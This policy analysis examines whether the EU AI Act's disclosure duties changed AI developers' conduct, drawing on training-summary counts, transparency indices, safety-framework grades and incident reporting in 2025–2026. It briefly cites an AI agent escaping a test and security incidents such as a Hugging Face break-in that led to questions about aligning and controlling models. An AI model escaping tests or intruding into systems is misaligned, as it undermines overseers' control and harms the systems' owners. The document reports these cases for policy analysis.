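The comparison with other industries fails most clearly for catastrophes. Before the disclosure rule, a large water supplier in Massachusetts had about one violation every two years. A hundred such suppliers would have around 50 violations a year, so a drop of a third, to about 33, would soon be visible in the records.

Now suppose that ten AI developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that a disclosure duty cuts this risk by a third. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is:

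- without the duty, 0.99^100 ≈ 37%
- with the duty, 0.9933^100 ≈ 51%

The duty would be extremely valuable, but a decade without a catastrophe would be fairly likely with or without it, so researchers could not tell from the record whether it had worked. Customers and investors would have the same difficulty judging a single company. A developer with a 2% annual risk of catastrophe has an 82% chance of a clean record after ten years, compared with 90% for a developer with a 1% risk.

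The mining study illustrates the problem. Congress acted because of a disaster, but Christensen and colleagues measured citations and injuries, which happen often enough to analyse. Research they cite counted only five mining disasters in the United States between 2000 and 2014. Fewer injuries may mean a company has become more careful in general, in which case disasters should become rarer too. But a mine can prevent many falls and crushed fingers without improving the ventilation that keeps explosive gas from building up.

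In AI, near misses could substitute for accident records, and they would be most informative where they share a cause with the feared disaster. An agent's escape from a test is some evidence about the risk of losing control of a more capable one, but almost none about whether a model would help a terrorist grow a virus. For that kind of danger, regulators would have to examine the tests and safeguards directly, because an accident record would come too late to be useful.

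## Has mandatory disclosure changed what AI developers do?

AI developers publish more about their training data than they did before the European Commission could enforce the AI Act, and the timing suggests that enforcement was largely why. Most of what they publish is vague. There is much less evidence that the EU's rules have changed how developers build, test or release models, partly because the documents most likely to show such changes go to the AI Office in confidence.

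### What providers have published since August 2025

The public summary of training content is the easiest duty to check, because a company has either published one or not. Large developers mostly ignored this duty for the first few months. GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral 3 all came out without a meaningful summary, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*.

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched company websites, model repositories and technical papers for the summaries of training content that the Act requires (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, but four from smaller organisations: Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria AI. Microsoft had published a similar document but had not labelled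 it as the required summary. In March, leading developers had still published no summaries, according to Tech Policy Press in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*.

Large developers published summaries as enforcement approached. In mid-2026, Maynard's *EU AI Act training transparency* counted summaries for eleven models from seven providers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. On 7 August, five days after the Commission gained the power to fine, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had assessed 39 summaries and found 20 still missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By early December, the lab had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that seemed to need one but had none (*GPAI Training Transparency*).

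The table gives the lab's results for ten large developers. The grades run from A+ to F and cover only the summaries the lab has finished assessing.

| Company | Signed the Code? | Summaries found | Summaries missing | Grade for transparency | Grade for usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | 1 | 1 | C+ | C+ |
| Anthropic | Yes | 9 | 6 | C to C+ | D+ |
| DeepSeek | No | 1 | 0 | D+ | D+ |
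| Google | Yes | 2 | 14 | C+ | C |
| IBM | Yes | 0 | 4 | None | None |
| Meta | No | 3 | 0 | C | D+ |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20 | 1 | D to C+ | F to C |
| Mistral AI | Yes | 5 | 2 | C | C |
| OpenAI | Yes | 7 | 4 | C+ | D+ |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | 2 | 0 | C to C+ | C |

The six leading developers that had published nothing in January had published 28 summaries between them by December, but 26 were still missing. Anthropic's missing summaries are all for older models, up to the 4.6 versions of Claude, and every later Claude model on the lab's lists has one. The company seems to have changed its practice during 2026 without going back to fill the gaps. Google has the most missing, partly because it publishes one document for a whole family of models where the lab expects several. Microsoft's total makes its record look better than it is, because it includes several small models from before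 August 2025 whose summaries were not due until 2027.

The number of summaries doubled between August and December, but the share of models with one did not rise. It was 66% (39 of 59) in August and 63% (80 of 126) in December. The lower share does not mean that compliance got worse, because companies kept releasing models and the researchers kept finding more of them. But publishing a summary with every new model does not yet seem to be routine.

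All 46 missing summaries belong to companies that signed the Code of Practice. The lab's list of missing summaries is preliminary and omits some obvious candidates, however, so this counts less against the signatories than it would if the list were complete. Alibaba and Moonshot, for example, appear on neither list, although the lab named both in August when it complained that Chinese companies were not publishing summaries.

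Safety frameworks show less change. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had published frameworks and that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) had not. All five companies with published frameworks released their first versions before the EU's duties began, so the Act can have affected only later versions. Mistral signed the Code and may have given the AI Office a framework in confidence.

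No one seems to have made a similar count of the Framework and Model Report summaries that the Code calls for. Such a count would be hard to make, because companies have to publish summaries only under certain conditions and could treat an existing system card as the summary. If a summary is missing, outsiders cannot tell whether the company broke its promise or decided that the conditions did not apply.

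### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The longest-running record of developers' openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities began in 2023. The index gives a company one point for each of 100 items that the company adequately discloses about its main model. These items cover the resources used to build the model, the model itself, and its use after release. Companies can reply to their draft scores before publication.

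| Edition | Companies | Items scored | Where the information came from | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The original 100 | Public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The same 100 | Reports from the companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | A revised and stricter set | Company reports for seven companies, and the researchers' own searches for six | 41 | 95 |

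These averages are hard to compare because in 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit reports. According to Wan and Klyman, each company used its report to disclose previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 items. Much of the rise therefore came from the researchers' request, which shows that companies will disclose some things without a law if somebody asks for them item by item.

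In 2025, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* added items on how companies acquire data and monitor use, and raised the standard for several others. It also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time. The stricter criteria and the new companies would both lower the average score. But among companies scored before, some fell much further than others under the same new criteria. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Google lost 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Some companies had stopped disclosing facts they used to publish. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed the computation and energy used to build its model, but in 2025 it did not.

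The fall in scores provides almost no evidence about the AI Act's effects, because the researchers finished scoring by October 2025, within about two months of the start of the EU's duties and well before anyone could enforce them. The 2025 edition is more useful as a baseline. It found that companies disclosed least about training data, training computation, how people use their models and what effects the models have. Of these, the Act requires public information only on training data, so a later edition could show whether scores for training data rise while the others stay low.

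Companies that had signed the Code scored slightly higher than those that had not, mostly because they disclosed more on matters such as usage policies. This is weak evidence that signing makes companies more open, since a company that is already open has less to lose by signing. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes differences between companies mainly to how much each chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than to industry-wide pressures.

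Openness in general can differ widely from compliance with a particular rule. IBM scored 95 in the 2025 index, the highest score in any edition, yet the Dublin researchers have found no EU training summary for any of its four models on their list. WRITER, also in the index's top three, has two models without one. These companies may have published the same facts elsewhere, but a rights holder who needs the standard document would have to search for them.

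### How informative are the training summaries?

The lab's grades come from a method developed by Blankvoort and colleagues, who broke the Commission's template into 242 questions, such as whether the document names the provider and whether it gives contact details. An assessor scores each answer 1, 0.5 or 0, and important questions count for more. The transparency grade covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, while the usefulness grade covers whether people can find and understand the information. A second assessor checks the result.

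In the January test, the Swiss AI Initiative's summary scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document scored 33% and 25%. Microsoft had answered the question of whether it used public data by saying that it follows all laws on personal information. By December, small European organisations still had the best grades, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had mostly Cs for transparency and Ds for usefulness.

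A company can get a C without having broken the law, because the researchers counted optional parts of the template as compulsory to reward companies that went beyond the minimum. A summary can also get a high grade without containing much information. Bria's model used only licensed data, for which the template has few questions, so the company could score well with a short document.

The specific faults are more informative than the grades. In August, AI Accountability Lab found that most providers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version they used. New versions come out regularly, so a publisher cannot tell whether its pages were included. No provider listed the websites it had crawled itself, although the template asks for the main ones. Some companies left out the names of their crawlers, which website owners need to block them. Microsoft wrote that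 it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, so readers cannot be sure whether it used them on a given model.

The documents were also hard to find. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its other model documentation. The researchers found some others almost by accident. A disclosure may satisfy a company's lawyers and still do little for its intended readers if they cannot find it.

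Some critics think better summaries would still be inadequate. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that accountability depends on the practices, standards and reasons behind a dataset, which a list of its contents does not reveal. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares current policies to nutrition labels that lawmakers designed with little regard for research on which disclosures work. Both criticisms apply to the template as well as to the companies, since the template asks for size only in broad bands and even a complete answer would be no more precise.

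### How do safety frameworks and system cards score?

In the most detailed grading of safety frameworks, from late 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so existing methods could have made up much of the shortfall.

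All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors, and most scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks worked better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. They checked whether a commitment appeared in the text, but did not assess whether it was a good one or whether the company kept it.

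These scores are a useful baseline for measuring the Code's effect. The Code calls for signatories to assign a risk executive and an internal auditor, and most frameworks scored zero on both points. If the Code is working, governance scores should rise faster than the rest, at least at companies that publish what they have told the AI Office.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, published a broader assessment in July 2026. Seven independent experts graded companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence collected up to 3 June. The table shows the three areas most closely related to disclosure. An overall score of 4.3 is an A+, 2.0 is a C and zero is an F.

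| Company | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

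The risk assessment grades draw heavily on system cards. The experts credited the top three companies with documenting tests and methods for bringing out dangerous capabilities. They criticised Google DeepMind's cards for giving less detail and found large gaps in xAI's, including the lack of any data on whether its model could automate AI research. No company had published a controlled experiment on whether its current flagship model helps people do harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests.

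The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, so another panel might have produced different grades. The institute also had to assume that companies' official documents were truthful. Using these grades to judge the Code is a further problem because signing it is one of the indicators for information sharing, so a company can get a better grade for signing even if it then does nothing differently.

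The institute gave the experts a list of the Code's provisions relevant to each area, but only as background. Their work therefore approximates a check of companies' documents against the Code. A proper check would go through the Code measure by measure, and for most measures an outsider would need the confidential Model Report.

### Have developers changed how they build, test or release models?

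There is very little good public evidence that the EU rules have changed what AI developers do. Good evidence would be a new test, safeguard or delay, with a date, that a company or regulator attributes to the rules.

The changes that most closely match the disclosure rules are in the content of safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI published fuller versions as European and American deadlines approached. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, misalignment and internal use. The addition on manipulation fits the EU rules well, because the Code requires every signatory to assess that risk and three others. The addition on internal use could just as easily have come from California's law. The framework describes what the company intends to do, so it doesn't show whether the tests themselves have changed.

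In other revisions, however, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. One of the institute's experts thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The timing fits the theory that companies make vaguer promises once a law can hold them to what they publish. But it fits commercial competition at least as well, and the companies' references to competitors support that explanation.

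The evidence on outside testing is similarly mixed. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders had finished testing only "after some period of broad internal use", so its staff were using the model widely before the results were in. In October 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over evaluators' publications because they were worried about trade secrets. Both companies have signed a Code that limits how long they can delay such publications. Anthropic decided the same month to give METR, an American evaluator, deeper access, but it did so voluntarily and not in response to any EU request.

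Security is even harder to judge, since companies rarely describe how they protect their models. The Commission's November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic were, according to Uuk, about how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The replies may be the best evidence of changed conduct, but they would show a response to the summer's incidents as much as to the law. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv in September that officials were in contact with leading developers about "planned changes" to the methods they use to align and control models, but did not claim that the Commission had asked for those changes.

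Harshvardhan Pandit, one of the researchers behind the summary grades, doubts how much such answers prove. A provider can report that it has fixed a problem, or that it has shut down one model and moved to another, Pandit told Soares. He thinks it matters more whether the regulator can stop the next incident, for example by requiring a company to keep agents off the internet until it has solved a safety problem.

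Developers have delayed releases, but no one has shown that the EU's disclosure rules caused the delays. OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra over cybersecurity concerns before releasing it in early September, according to Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026). In June the US Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. That order affected the release immediately and did not depend on Anthropic publishing anything.

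*Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that ten leading AI companies committed in October to improving data protection, after the UK Information Commissioner's Office had called for evidence. These are promises, and they concern personal data rather than dangerous capabilities. Still, the case suggests that an inquiry can influence companies before it leads to any penalty, particularly when the regulator already has strong legal powers.

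### What OpenAI's incident reports suggest

OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is mixed evidence. It reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, which it would have had no EU duty to do before August 2025. But it did not report the RubyGems incident, and it probably did not report the one at DseWiki. Outside researchers revealed both. If the duty had made OpenAI generally more forthcoming with regulators, the AI Office should have heard about those incidents from the company first.

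The Act requires reports only of serious incidents, and neither case clearly qualified, so OpenAI may have followed the law as it understood it. If so, the missing reports are evidence of how narrow the duty is.

OpenAI's voluntary reporting framework can also be read in two ways. The company announced it on 16 September, 45 days after enforcement began, nine days after the Commission publicly warned companies to take incident reports seriously, and five days after the RubyGems revelations. How soon it followed the RubyGems revelations suggests that embarrassment was the main cause. However, OpenAI published six case reports with the framework, and those probably took more than five days to prepare. Work may have begun after the Hugging Face break-in, or when the company first had to organise its reporting for the AI Office.

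The content of OpenAI's framework suggests that the EU AI Act was not the main reason for it. OpenAI built the framework around misalignment and published the reports, whereas a company that mainly wanted to comply would have built it around the Act's list of harms and sent the reports to EU regulators. The Act may have helped by requiring OpenAI to track incidents in the first place, but pressure from the press, employees and other developers would be enough to explain the framework.

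### Why cause is hard to establish

The EU's rules took effect while the same companies faced several other pressures. California's law on frontier developers has applied since January 2026 and also requires safety frameworks and incident reports. A separate California law, AB 2013, required developers to publish summaries of their training data from 1 January. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that on 18 November xAI asked an appeals court to suspend AB 2013 while its challenge continues. A company that improves its documents in 2026 could be preparing for regulators in Europe or the United States.

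The summer's incidents then brought press investigations and, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed the idea. Current and former employees were also voicing their fears in public. Any improvement that autumn therefore has several plausible causes, some of which would have existed without any EU rules.

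Companies also knew about the Act long before it applied. A developer that improved its documents in 2024 to prepare for 2025 would show little change when the duty began, so a simple before-and-after comparison would understate the law's effect. Companies may have signed the Code because they already followed most of it. OpenAI's July account of how its work fits the Code, which Daws reported, does not show whether the company changed its practices, because practices older than the Code could also fit it.

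Finally, there are very few frontier developers. Suppose a researcher compares Meta with six large companies that signed the whole Code (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI) and finds that Meta has the worst safety practices of the seven. If signing made no difference and each company were equally likely to come last, the chance of this result would be:

1 ÷ 7 ≈ 14%

Researchers usually rule out chance only if it would produce a result at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. With only one large company outside the Code, even the most extreme possible ranking could not meet that standard. Researchers would need evidence of how the result came about, such as internal emails or interviews with staff who made the decisions.

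### Comparing signatories with Meta

Meta, which did not sign the Code, has so far published a training summary for all three of its models on the Dublin lab's lists. xAI, which rejected the Code's transparency chapter, has done so for both of its models. Four signatories, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, have together published 23 of the 49 summaries they seem to owe, and signatories' summaries get much the same grades as other developers'. The Act requires the summary whether or not a developer signs the Code, and there is no sign that signing improves compliance with this duty.

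In the Future of Life Institute's index, Meta was the only one of the eight previously graded companies to improve its overall grade between winter 2025 and summer 2026. The index's experts credited it with a more detailed safety framework. New indicators on military use and past incidents may have lowered other companies' grades, but Meta's result at least shows that a developer can improve without signing the EU's code of practice.

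One difference between companies suggests that the Code may influence which risks they examine. The institute's experts noted that Meta had left out tests for manipulation, while Google DeepMind, which signed the Code, added the subject to its framework. This is a single difference between two companies, and the comparison has been harder to interpret since September, when Meta joined the White House agreement on audits and internal controls.

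### Comparing August 2025 with August 2026

Comparing the two dates is more useful because the duty to publish training summaries was the same on both, and only the Commission's power to punish was new. In the first five months of the duty, before the Commission had that power, none of six leading developers published a summary. Within days of the Commission gaining it, the Dublin lab had found 39 summaries, including some from developers that had long published nothing.

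By January 2026, Hugging Face and the Swiss AI Initiative had published summaries in the EU's format, with far fewer lawyers than Google and OpenAI, which told Euractiv that month that they were still working out the requirements. The larger companies may have needed more time, since the template came out only in July 2025, but the smaller developers' summaries weaken that explanation. California's AB 2013 does not convincingly explain the delay either. Its deadline passed on 1 January 2026, and two months later researchers still could not find a summary in the EU's format from the leading developers.

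In August, the lab could find only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, that had published a summary of its training data. By December, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent had published theirs too. None of the three had signed the Code, and scandals at American laboratories gave them no obvious reason to publish. In the meantime, the Commission had written to developers that had not published summaries. It has not named the recipients, so outsiders cannot confirm that the letters prompted these companies to publish, but enforcement is the simplest explanation.

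The same comparison is not yet possible for safety practices, because SaferAI's scores date from 2025 and the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence two months before enforcement began. A new round of grading in 2027 could provide scores from after enforcement began, though by then New York's and Illinois's laws will also be in force.

### Comparing Europe with other markets

If the EU's rules made developers more cautious, they might release models later in Europe or sell a safer version there. GovAI's study found no strong evidence that the AI Act delayed releases, which suggests that the disclosure duties had not driven models out of Europe before enforcement began. The study does not rule out an effect on safety. Developers usually sell much the same model everywhere, so a safeguard added to meet EU rules would also protect customers in the United Kingdom and the United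 States, and a comparison between markets would not detect it.

Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AISI before release, but it published the training summary that EU law requires for the same model. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) linked the decision not to submit the model to a wider worry about openness. The company met a binding duty and declined a voluntary request, as supporters of legislation would predict. But the request was also more demanding. The summary, which the Dublin researchers graded C for transparency and D+ for usefulness, took little effort to write, whereas AISI's testers might have found a reason to delay the release.
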